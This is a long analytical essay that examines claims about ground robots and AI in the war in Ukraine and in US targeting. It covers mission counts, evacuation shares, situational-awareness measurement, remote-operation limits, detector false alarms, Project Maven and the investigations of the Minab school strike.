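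National Guard figures also suggest that drones carry cargo far more often than they evacuate people. According to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів*, the Guard's aerial and ground drones delivered nearly 6,200 tonnes of cargo and evacuated 499 service members, including the dead. Even if every load had weighed 600 kilograms, near the top of the range for a supply robot, the drones would have carried more than 20 loads for each person evacuated.

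#### Points for success

The ministry takes its count from a reward system. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's software for tracking operations, and earn "e-points" to spend on equipment in an online marketplace. Bidochko adds that the system verifies completed missions. The total is more reliable than a loose estimate because someone has to show that the robot did the job.

But a failed mission earns nothing and isn't included in the total. The 33-day rescue would count as one success, and the six destroyed robots would not be counted. Plis describes another unit that lost five robots in a row on a single mission. If, hypothetically, one attempt in four failed, the 31,398 successes in October would have required about 41,900 attempts. We can't tell from the total whether the real failure rate is higher or lower than that, or whether it changed during the year.

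The reward points may also lead units to log runs they once left unrecorded, and perhaps to split one load between two trips. Neither change would make anyone safer, though splitting a load can be a sensible precaution against losing everything at once.

Ukraine's official figures sometimes conflict even when both come from the military. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) compares that claim with the General Staff's separate tally of 3,213 for the whole period since 2022. One year's count can't exceed the total, so either the two figures use different definitions or one is wrong. The mission count could have similar problems.

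### All evacuations, or 0.3%?

The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now conduct all its battlefield evacuations. But UA.News reported in November 2026 that robots account for at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations, and Plis had already given a range of 0.25% to 0.3% in September. He said that most wounded soldiers still walk, are carried by others, or travel by armoured vehicle, car, quad bike or motorcycle.

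Part of the gap exists because the brigade has a battalion devoted to ground robots, while many units have only just begun using them. The brigade also includes dead soldiers in its claim, whereas a medical evacuation normally means moving someone who needs treatment.

But these differences probably aren't enough to reconcile the figures. If the brigade accounts for more than 0.3% of the evacuations that Plis counts, its robots alone would push the national share above 0.3%. A brigade in heavy fighting could easily account for more than that, and other units use robots for evacuation too.

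The mission totals raise the same doubt. If only 1% of August's 25,143 robot missions had brought back a wounded person, robots would have carried out about 250 evacuations. If those were 0.3% of all medical evacuations, Ukraine would have carried out some 84,000 that month, which looks far too many if each one is a newly wounded soldier leaving a position.

The most likely explanation is that the brigade and the Medical Forces are counting different journeys. The brigade refers to evacuation from the battlefield, the part of the journey a robot can cover. The Medical Forces may count every medical transfer, including those from the meeting point to the stabilisation point and on to hospital, and perhaps transfers of sick soldiers too. This is an inference, because Plis's published remarks don't define the total. It is also possible that successful robot evacuations make up less than 1% of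 missions, or that the brigade's "all" allows for exceptions.

A more useful figure would be the share of wounded soldiers whom robots carry out of the kill zone, counting each soldier once. It should lie between 0.3% and 100%, and the published numbers don't narrow that range much, though they do show that the 3rd Assault Brigade isn't typical.

### Did 22,000 missions save 22,000 lives?

On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. In a post quoted by the Greek news site Newsit, he wrote that lives had been saved more than 22,000 times because a robot had gone into the most dangerous areas instead of a soldier.

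Zelensky's claim can't be right if it means that robots prevented 22,000 deaths. Without the robots, each trip would have had to kill an average of one soldier, and no army could keep supplying its trenches with losses that high. He may have meant only that a soldier avoided danger 22,000 times, which is more reasonable but still assumes that a soldier would otherwise have made each trip.

The worked example for supply runs assumes that each mission replaced two soldiers who each faced a 2% risk of being hit. On that assumption, 22,000 missions would have prevented 880 casualties (22,000 × 2 × 2%), including both wounded and dead. It also assumes one casualty per 100 missions among operators and recovery crews, or 220 in total.

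| What soldiers would have done without robots | Casualties avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| Two soldiers make every run | 880 | 660 |
| Two soldiers make only the most urgent 40% of runs | 352 | 132 |
| Two soldiers make five trips to carry each robot load | 4,400 | 4,180 |

The 2% risk is invented, so none of these figures is an estimate of what happened. But even with the risk fixed, the net saving varies about thirtyfold depending on what soldiers would have done otherwise. Aerial drones already bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions, and where a drone could have made the delivery, the ground robot may not have spared any soldier the trip.

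#### The 30% model

The other widely repeated figure comes from a 2024 model by Ukraine's General Staff, which estimated that units with regular support from ground robots could lose up to 30% fewer soldiers. The estimate applies only to those units, not to the whole army.

The figure of up to 30% fewer casualties is a modelled estimate. Ukraine's government financed its first robot purchases in November 2024, so there was hardly any systematic use to measure when the estimate was made. Euromaidan Press has since presented it as an achieved result, reporting that the General Staff has "credited" the robots with the reduction. Bidochko correctly presents it as a model and adds that the result is specific to Ukraine's war, with its shortage of soldiers, fairly static front and repeated supply routes under constant drone surveillance.

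More than 100 units began using robots between January and May 2026, so analysts could test the prediction by comparing the change in these units' casualty rates with the change in units that started later. They would have to allow for how heavy the fighting was in each sector, and they would need casualty figures for each unit, which armies at war rarely publish.

Bohdan Korylchuk, head of the medical service in the Khartiia corps, made a similar prediction. He told journalists that more robots and armoured vehicles would raise front-line soldiers' survival by 30% and cut evacuation times from eight hours to three. His forecast depends on both kinds of vehicle, and he puts the current shortage of armoured medical vehicles at 80%.

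### Holding and taking ground

Few of the robots' missions involve combat, but those missions get much of the publicity. The robot credited with holding a position for 45 days in late 2025 needed servicing every 48 hours. "Robots do not bleed," Mykola Zinkevych of Ukraine's Third Army Corps said, as quoted by Kirichenko.

If two soldiers would otherwise have stayed at the position throughout, the robot spared them 90 soldier-days there. It needed about 22 rounds of servicing, which would have taken less than two soldier-days in total if two mechanics worked for an hour each time. But the mechanics' journeys could matter more than their working time. Soldiers can stay in a trench for weeks, so if mechanics had to cross the kill zone every second day, they might have made more dangerous trips than a garrison would have. If the robot drove back to them, they faced much less danger, but the position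 stood empty while they worked. The corps' claim that only the robot was present doesn't show which arrangement it used.

Zelensky's April post also announced that robots and drones had captured an enemy position without infantry for the first time in the war. He said the Russian soldiers surrendered and Ukraine lost nobody. This is his own account, but machines could plausibly take a position this way, because nobody has to fight through a trench if the soldiers in it surrender. Holding ground is harder, and Kirichenko notes that soldiers still have to clear and hold terrain when small Russian groups infiltrate Ukrainian lines, particularly in towns.

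Two raids on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast, allow a rough comparison of raiding with and without people. In August 2024 Ukrainian special forces crossed by sea, fought, destroyed equipment and withdrew. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat put ashore a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting, which engaged targets there. No Ukrainian landed in the second raid, a benefit that came from distance and did not depend on how well the targeting software worked. The two raids had different tasks, so they don't show that one robot can do what the commandos did.

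Later attacks have used many more machines, including 28 armed robots near Lyman, according to Russian sources cited by Defense Express in *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*.

### Plans to replace a third of the front line

The Third Army Corps wants to replace about a third of its front-line troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026, according to Mint, citing Reuters. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, says infantry now performs only about 10% of the tasks it did before drones dominated the battlefield. The Defence Ministry aims for robots to handle all front-line logistics.

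Production has to keep up with these plans. In April the ministry announced 25,000 ground robots for the first half of the year. By mid-May units had placed more than 3,000 orders through the military's online marketplace and received just over 1,000 robots, not counting direct purchases. In August the ministry reported that it had signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots since January, almost twice the previous year's total, though these may not all have been delivered.

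A corps that replaces a third of its front-line troops with robots won't need a third fewer people. Each additional machine generally requires another operator, and the robots need mechanics, spare parts and instructors. Biletskyi told LB.ua that armour still has a huge role, because infantry on foot are more likely to be hit than infantry in armoured vehicles. For some journeys, robots should therefore be compared with well-protected vehicles, which Ukraine is also short of.

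## Situational awareness: what sensors add and what remote operators miss

A soldier who sends a robot up a supply road can't see or hear the road directly and has to learn about it from a screen. Governments told the United Nations that AI would improve situational awareness, but whether machines make up for that loss depends partly on what awareness means. Most researchers start from a definition published in 1995 by Mica Endsley, an American specialist in how people work with complex machines.

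### One truck, three levels

Endsley's three levels of situational awareness are perception, comprehension and projection. Her definition, quoted in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* (Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2016), limits perception to elements "within a volume of time and space" and projection to the near future.

Suppose a sentry in a trench notices a vehicle on a track two kilometres away. Perception is seeing that it is a pickup truck coming from the east at about 30 kilometres an hour. Comprehension is working out whose truck it is and why it is there. Both armies drive similar trucks, but the next supply run isn't due until dark, so this one may be hostile or lost. Projection is predicting that the truck will reach the trench in four minutes unless it turns off or stops behind the trees to let soldiers out.

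Each level depends on the one before, but a level can fail even when the one before it succeeds. A sentry can see every detail of the truck and still mistake it for the supply run.

A camera on a pole could collect sensor data by recording a truck. If somebody marked the truck on a digital map, several units would have a shared record of it. But nobody is aware of the truck until they look at the map, understand the marker and work out what the truck is likely to do, so a commander can be unaware of a truck that is correctly marked on his screen.

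Some researchers would reject that distinction. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, describes a rival view in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and displays. On that view, a better map is by definition better awareness. This may suit someone designing a headquarters, but it is less useful for judging safety, because somebody has to decide whether to fire at the truck and the outcome depends on what that person knows. Other critics argue that dividing awareness into three levels is too simple, since expectations also guide where people look. A sentry who expects a supply run may not look closely enough at the truck to notice that it's the wrong one.

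### Measuring what someone knows

The best-tested method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. An experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment and asks the operator questions that have right answers. For the truck, one question per level might be:

| Level | Question during the freeze |
|---|---|
| Perception | Where is the vehicle? |
| Comprehension | Whose is it? |
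| Projection | Where will it be in two minutes? |

The experimenter then compares the answers with what was true in the simulation. Moens and colleagues report an analysis of 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ, for example between experts and beginners. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the method as intended, with proper freezes and enough participants. Both percentages count every undetected difference as a failure of the method, but some of the expected differences may not have existed.

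SAGAT has weaknesses too. It partly tests memory, so an operator who would normally glance at the map to find the truck may fail a question about its location when she can't see the map. Reviews also disagree about whether the freezes disturb the task.

Asking operators afterwards how well they understood the situation is much easier. The most common questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), and most studies that compared it with question-based scores found no significant correlation. An operator who never noticed the truck doesn't know she missed anything, and can honestly give herself a high mark. Self-ratings also tend to follow confidence and workload, and people whose mission went well may rate their awareness higher afterwards. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, people with higher SART scores tended to be more confident in their answers and to get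 fewer of them right. A drone crew's report that a new display lets it see everything is therefore mostly evidence of the crew's confidence.

Success is also a poor substitute for measuring situational awareness, because a sentry who shoots at a truck without identifying it may happen to be right. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between awareness and performance.

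Situation awareness is harder to measure outside a simulator. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out that SAGAT's pauses for questions are a problem in real traffic, and they would be a bigger problem in battle. Researchers can instead ask questions while the task continues, but that method detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, and operators can delay answering until they are less busy. Eye tracking avoids interrupting operators, but it doesn't show whether they recognised what they looked at.

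### Wider and longer watch

Machines help most clearly with perception. A drone can look behind a wood that blocks a sentry's view, and a fixed camera can watch a track all night. Neither needs AI, but somebody has to watch the video.

The defence publisher Janes reports a Ukrainian ministry statement that the country's detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, or about 3,300 a day. If each stream lasted 20 minutes, watching them all would take nearly 140 people a day, each working an eight-hour shift without a break. The ministry's Avengers software searches video for vehicles and equipment. *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, an earlier announcement from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says the software also reduces errors from fatigue. Some drones run recognition software on board. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities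 for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American research institute CSIS, describes systems that can lock on to a target up to two kilometres away, about the distance at which the sentry noticed the truck.

Ukrainian officials put the detection rate at 70%, but accounts differ on what the 70% is a share of. In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the mission that assists Ukraine, describes it as 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video. In UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network* it is 70% of "unique" pieces of equipment, and in Janes it is 70% of all targets. If a tank appears in ten videos and the software spots it in one, that could count as one success out of one or one out of ten. It is also hard to count tanks hidden so well that neither people nor software noticed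 them.

The software has needed the most work on detecting hidden equipment. The ministry was still developing night detection when it announced the 70% figure, and was still improving detection of camouflaged forces and forces in dense woods when it published *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*. The case for using cameras to watch more places for longer is strong because cameras can plainly do this, but the case for the AI that searches their video rests largely on one ministry's figures. A detection rate also doesn't measure how many false alarms people had to dismiss.

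### Delta as a shared picture

Understanding a situation usually takes more than one view of it. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images in one map-based platform. Volunteers from the group Aerorozvidka created it because drone crews had to pass sightings to artillery through long radio conversations, during which targets often disappeared. This account comes from RBC-Ukraine's *Секрет українських перемог* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

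Sources disagree on whether Ukraine's DELTA digital combat system began in 2014, 2015 or 2016. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, the Defence Ministry took it over in 2023 and the defence sector had officially adopted it by August 2024. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), citing Le Monde, reports about 250,000 users. UA.News' *Ukraine will grant Germany access to the DELTA digital combat system* describes a letter of intent under which Germany is to be the first partner country with access.

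Andreasen describes how a sighting gets onto the map. An operator may have thirty live feeds on one dashboard, some from neighbouring units. When Avengers flags a probable vehicle in one of them, a person checks the image and classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as a car of unknown allegiance. They then publish a marker with the image, the location, the time and the name of whoever reported it. A commander who wants to know whether the vehicle is still moving can message the crew directly. If another crew later sees the vehicle unloading Ukrainian ammunition, it can add that to the same marker, and everyone who opens the marker sees the correction.

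In this process the software helps with perception, while people do most of the comprehension. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine* describes a command post where live video shows green boxes around Russian equipment, blue boxes around Ukrainian equipment, and orange boxes where the two are hard to tell apart. An orange box around the truck would show the sentry's commander that something is there without identifying whose it is, which is better than a green or blue box that is wrong.

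A marker can also mislead. The truck needs four minutes to reach the trench, so a marker that is five minutes old still shows it two kilometres away after it has arrived. If two crews report the truck separately, it can appear as two trucks. Andreasen wants the US Army to buy Delta, but he also wants units to train with stale tracks, duplicate reports, conflicting classifications and decoys.

His best evidence for the shared picture is a recent exercise at an American-run training centre in Germany, where a Ukrainian team about the size of a platoon stopped a US armoured brigade. The American crews often saw parts of the fight, but the information didn't move through their formation quickly enough. The result is impressive but hard to credit to the shared picture, because the Ukrainians also brought specialised strike and electronic warfare crews and could act without asking a distant headquarters.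 The outcome also doesn't measure how well each side understood the situation.

Projection has the least evidence behind it. Software can do it well when physics determines the outcome, and Delta includes programs that calculate the paths of artillery shells. Software can also extend the truck's track along the road to get an arrival time, but whether the truck will stop, turn or attack depends on the driver's intentions, which can change. Ukraine has developed an AI assistant called SPECTR to help commanders decide faster when planning attacks, according to RBC-Ukraine, but a faster plan could still rest on a bad guess about what the enemy will do.

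### Does sharing more make people more aware?

Buchler and colleagues tested this in a two-week military exercise. The staffs of an American division and two brigades, one American and one British, dealt with simulated bombs, demonstrations and threats to polling sites. Twice a day the exercise stopped and a SAGAT quiz, averaging eight questions, appeared on their screens. Some questions were about the present, such as whether the unit had troops in contact with the enemy, and one was about what type of target the enemy would attack in the next two hours. The researchers then compared the scores of 89 people with records of who had emailed whom.

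In the first week, the researchers found no relationship between email and awareness. In the second, people with higher awareness scores tended to receive email from more colleagues and send it to fewer. Writing messages may have distracted people from the battle, or people who knew less may have written more often to ask questions. The researchers couldn't tell which because they didn't have the contents of the emails. Staff also tended to exchange email with colleagues whose awareness was similar to their own, so what the best-informed people knew may not have reached the others.

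Sharing a sighting is easier on Delta than by email, because a crew publishes it once and anyone with permission can open it. A shared map should therefore reduce the distraction of writing messages, but an operator still can't watch thirty feeds at once. Buchler and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which giving people more information, all of it relevant, didn't improve their performance and lowered their awareness. Participants rated their own awareness, so that finding is weaker than the one about performance.

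### What a screen leaves out

An operator who drives a robot by video gets only the information it sends back, whereas someone driving a truck notices a great deal without trying.

A single camera flattens the scene, so a dark patch ahead might be a shadow or a hole. A driver on the spot could usually tell by using both eyes and moving her head slightly. A camera fixed to the robot tilts with it, so the ground can look level in the picture while the machine is close to rolling over. The operator can't see anything outside the frame, such as a wire beside the left track, and can't hear an approaching drone unless the robot carries a microphone. The operator also can't smell leaking gas, which may be the main danger to a rescuer searching a collapsed building, though a gas sensor on the robot can provide that warning.

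The operator also loses the feel of the machine. A driver on board notices wheels slipping or a motor straining before the vehicle stops. On a remote operator's screen, a still picture could mean that the robot is stuck, the video has frozen or the link has failed. When the robot is partly automated, the operator also may not know whether she or the software is steering.

Video delay makes all of this worse. A robot moving at 15 kilometres an hour covers about four metres a second. If the video and the returning command together take half a second, the delay adds about two metres to the distance the robot covers while the operator reacts. She can reduce that to about 70 centimetres by slowing the robot to 5 kilometres an hour, but a 20-kilometre route then takes four hours instead of 80 minutes, which gives the enemy more time to find the robot.

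#### Forty minutes in a ravine

American bomb-disposal teams met these problems long before the war in Ukraine. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, operated a Talon robot every day in Afghanistan in 2013. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, he describes spending nearly 40 minutes on one mission driving it down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of the robot's four cameras gave a clear view from above of what its tracks were about to hit, so every few metres he stopped, switched between cameras and tried to build a three-dimensional picture from four grainy images.

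The rest of the team and its guards were exposed while he did this, and poor depth perception prolonged their exposure. If five people waited for 40 minutes, that would be more than three person-hours in a dangerous place. Their risk per hour was presumably far lower than that of a technician kneeling over the bomb, so the robot could easily still be worth using.

Losing contact with the robot was a more serious problem. This often happened to Rivero's team when buildings or ditches came between the robot and the operator, and he calls it the most common cause of mission failure. The team leader then had to approach the bomb and disarm it by hand, so the robot had not spared him any danger, and the failed attempt had already kept everyone there longer.

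This is one man's recollection of one model of robot, and newer cameras are better. But picture quality also depends on the connection. Rivero reports that in Ukraine the Starlink satellite link often carries as little as 10 megabits per second, which gives operators poor pictures.

#### What experiments can add

Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task and found that their awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased. This is a concern for armies that hope one person will supervise several robots, particularly since people's attention can also drift when automation does the work. The 20% figure shouldn't be applied to a supply road, where the tasks and pressures are different.

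The experiment compares busier operators with less busy ones, so it can't show how much awareness a driver loses by moving from the cab to a screen. A direct test would have the same people drive the same simulated course from the cab and from a screen, and would pause the simulation at the same points to ask the same questions about holes, slopes and approaching vehicles. A third condition should give the remote driver video from an overhead drone.

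The third condition matters because remote operators don't have to rely on the robot's own cameras. Rivero's team raised a camera on a mast above its armoured vehicle to see the ground around the robot, and he proposes using small drones to do the same for ground robots. A remote driver with a view from above might notice an ambush that a driver in a cab would miss, even if she still misjudges the depth of a ditch. None of this requires AI, but software that marked holes or warned of a dangerous tilt could help further, and the same experiment could measure how much.

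### The danger behind the headset

A remote pilot who concentrates on a distant place can lose track of what is happening around her. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a first-person-view (FPV) drone pilot working several kilometres from the front. Enemy drones regularly target operators like her, and her video headset may strongly reduce her awareness of her surroundings. A teammate therefore watches the sky, although he is also following her video and passing on reports from another drone.

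The teammate also helps with her remote task. When her drone loses its link during the final approach, she can't tell whether jamming, distance or a fault caused it, or whether the drone is still heading for its target. He can see from the other drone's video that hers hit the target.

But the lookout is also a second person within the enemy's reach. If his warnings halve the pilot's risk and he faces the same reduced risk himself, their combined risk equals that of a pilot working alone. If the warnings cut the risk by less than half, the lookout increases expected casualties, though he may still be worth having for the mission. Working from a cellar can protect both of them better than posting a lookout in the open, and an operator who drives from a tablet can at least look up. Neither helps much when the crew has to go outside to launch the next drone or repair an antenna.

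## Whether faster information is better information

The sentry's truck was four minutes from the trench. If software cut the delay in reporting it from five minutes to one, the sentry would have three minutes to take cover, ask whose truck it is or prepare to fire. Supporters of military AI make the same argument on a larger scale, and it has three premises:

1. AI shortens the time between sensing something and understanding it.
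2. Earlier understanding allows earlier action.
3. Earlier action reduces harm.

All three hold if the report is right and the sentry takes cover. But if the software labels a friendly supply truck hostile and the sentry fires at once, the speed does harm, because with another minute the sentry might have recognised the driver.

### Where the delay is

A sensor collects information and a link transmits it. People or software then process it, a person reviews the result, and a commander decides what to do. The table uses invented numbers for a single object and for AI that makes processing 20 times faster.

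| Stage | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collection (waiting for a drone to pass over) | 10 | 10 |
| Transmission | 1 | 1 |
| Processing (finding the object in the video) | 20 | 1 |
| Human review | 2 | 2 |
| Decision | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

The whole chain becomes less than twice as fast. Even perfect software could save only one more minute, so a commander who wants to go faster has to buy more drones or shorten the time for review and decision.

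When many objects arrive together, speeding up one stage can lengthen the wait at the next. Suppose analysts find 20 possible targets an hour by eye and one reviewer can check 30, so hardly anything waits. If software flags 300 an hour, 270 are still unchecked after the first hour, and the last of them will wait nine hours. The headquarters could bring in nine more reviewers. If they reject two alerts in three, 100 an hour go on to a commander who has time for 40, so alerts now wait for the commander instead. Software could rank the 100 by urgency, which helps if the ranking is good. Otherwise the commander has to spend less time on each decision or leave some of them unmade.

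### What Maven speeds up

The best-known attempt to shorten this chain is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. By December of that year, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand to train its software, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. The current Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, puts many sources of information on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video, and the user can then compare the aircraft or weapons available, order a strike and watch the result in the same program. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

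The case that AI speeds up processing is strong, since people can't look at everything modern sensors record. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says his staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that did all the gathering would let analysts finish the same work about 33 times faster, or think about each case for much longer.

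Officials have claimed very large gains in targeting speed. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits image recognition with a tenfold increase and language models with a further fivefold increase. General John Cogbill said in August 2024 that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could complete a "target pass" in under one minute, C4ISRNET reported. A target pass means using software to identify a possible target and sending it digitally to the unit that will fire, according to MeriTalk (2024). These figures come without error rates, and the speed of a target pass doesn't show how long anyone spent checking that the target was what it seemed to be.

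#### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most widely quoted evidence comes from the same corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), followed the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises. With Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that chose urgent targets during the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history.

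The comparison is impressive, but it covers efficiency and leaves out errors, and it compares an exercise with a war. Scarlet Dragon ends with units firing at practice targets, which is easier than finding an enemy who hides among civilians. Probasco drew on anonymous interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who had helped to develop the system. Some of them were frank about its limits. Soldiers recalled that the algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and that they worked with the developers to improve it, a fix that depended on their noticing the problem.

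Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, which is one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to dismiss an obvious tractor, but it's too short to find out whether a building's use has changed since someone last described it.

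Maven is also used for work in which a mistake does much less harm. An error might send a truck to the wrong depot, for example. DefenseScoop reports that since October 2025 an intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division has used tools built in Maven to combine data on personnel, equipment and property. Its leaders say the tools reduce staff work.

### 288 alerts

How a detector affects the people who review its alerts depends heavily on how rare real threats are. Suppose sensors record 10,000 objects, 100 of them real threats, and a detector finds 90% of the threats but wrongly flags 2% of the other objects.

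| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless objects | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 alerts are real, a precision of 31%. The detector rarely flags any given harmless object, but there are 99 harmless objects for each threat, so false alerts outnumber true ones.

The accuracy figure hides this. The detector classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise 97.9% accuracy, but a detector that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate.

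The detector is still very useful. At two minutes each, people would need 333 hours to check all 10,000 objects but only 9.6 hours to check the 288 alerts. However, they would miss ten threats among the 9,712 objects that nobody checks.

A headquarters under pressure to go faster could cut each review to 20 seconds and finish in 96 minutes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers wrongly confirm 2% of the false alerts when they have two minutes for each and 10% when they have 20 seconds. The faster review would save eight hours but put about 20 harmless objects on the target list instead of about four. Six reviewers taking two minutes per alert could also finish in 96 minutes, but that would use some of the staff the software was supposed to save.

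The same detector's alerts are less reliable where threats are rarer. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were threats, 83% of its alerts would be real, compared with about 4% if only ten were. A test on a range full of tanks is therefore a poor predictor of how many alerts will be false in a town with one tank and thousands of cars.

### Acting on a wrong picture

Whether a precision of 31% is tolerable depends on how people respond to an alert. If soldiers go to a shelter, they lose some time if the alert is false, and going may save their lives if it is real. They should act quickly and check afterwards, at least until there are so many false alarms that they stop going. If a unit fires a missile at every alert, it hits 198 harmless objects. The argument for speed is therefore much stronger for warnings than for strikes.

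A missed threat can do more damage when people have received a reassuring message. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report on the Army's review, states that the soldiers had been in bunkers since seven that morning. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear", and they took off their helmets and other protective gear. The drone, which radar had not detected, came through the roof of the command post about 20 minutes later.

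The AP report mentions no AI, but the case is relevant because the soldiers got the message promptly and acting on it put them in more danger. If the announcement had come half an hour later, they would still have been in the bunkers. Nobody would deliberately delay messages in a warning system, but an "all clear" needs better evidence than an alarm because a mistaken "all clear" does much more harm than a false alarm.

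### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in the Los Angeles Times. The article draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

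Information that could have saved the school had been available for years. The building stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

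Staff fed that listing into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven also helped staff choose the weapons for the campaign, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier wars, but before this one they did much of that work in several minutes.

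Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, went from ten people to one. These teams might have objected, but none of their members reviewed the Minab site.

If one person needed half an hour to compare a site's listing with recent satellite images, reviewing 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or just over six working days for ten people. The half-hour is a guess, and Bloomberg's reporters say it is unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site. But a check of this kind was feasible for a campaign that the military planned in advance.

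#### Was AI a cause?

No published official finding shows that AI caused the strike on a school in Iran. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was due to human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

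Early suspicion also fell on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and used within Maven. Defense One (2026) considered it misleading to treat Claude as the system behind the targeting, since it is only one part of Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a larger but still indirect role for AI. They said some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They said this combined with the outdated information, the compressed schedule and the missing civilian-harm staff to produce the error.

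A United Nations fact-finding mission focused on the failure to verify and concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, says the mission believed the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission also said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials in Bloomberg's account don't mention this intelligence, but that claim and the outdated listing could both be true.

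AI didn't create the false listing, which predated Maven's use in this war. The more plausible charge is that Maven let staff approve targets much faster than anyone was checking them, and that some staff thought the software was doing the checking. That would make AI a contributing condition, but the evidence comes from anonymous officials. Settling the question would require records of what Maven displayed about the site and who looked at it, which the full Pentagon report may contain. International Business Times UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) said in October that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections, and there was no sign of it by early December.

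Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This is a promising use of speed, because software could compare 1,000 listings with recent images far sooner than ten people could. The feature would have helped at Minab only if it could also recognise a school from above or read the analyst's note in the separate system. It will raise false alarms, but these only delay a strike.

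### Minutes in a crisis

Speed may also increase the risk of escalation when two armed states are close to war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) cites a definition of escalation that includes a move from peace to violence, or from limited to severe violence. Better information could prevent this, for example by stopping a captain from firing on an approaching fishing boat or a government from mobilising because it mistook an exercise for an invasion.

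Faster machines could leave leaders less time to think. Suppose an attack would arrive 20 minutes after the first warning, and analysts need 15 of those minutes to work out what the warning means, which leaves leaders five minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to three minutes, leaders have 17, which makes a mistaken war less likely. But if the rival then uses AI to prepare and launch attacks faster, so that the warning comes only eight minutes before the attack arrives, leaders have five minutes again, and they now depend on an analysis that nobody has had time to check.

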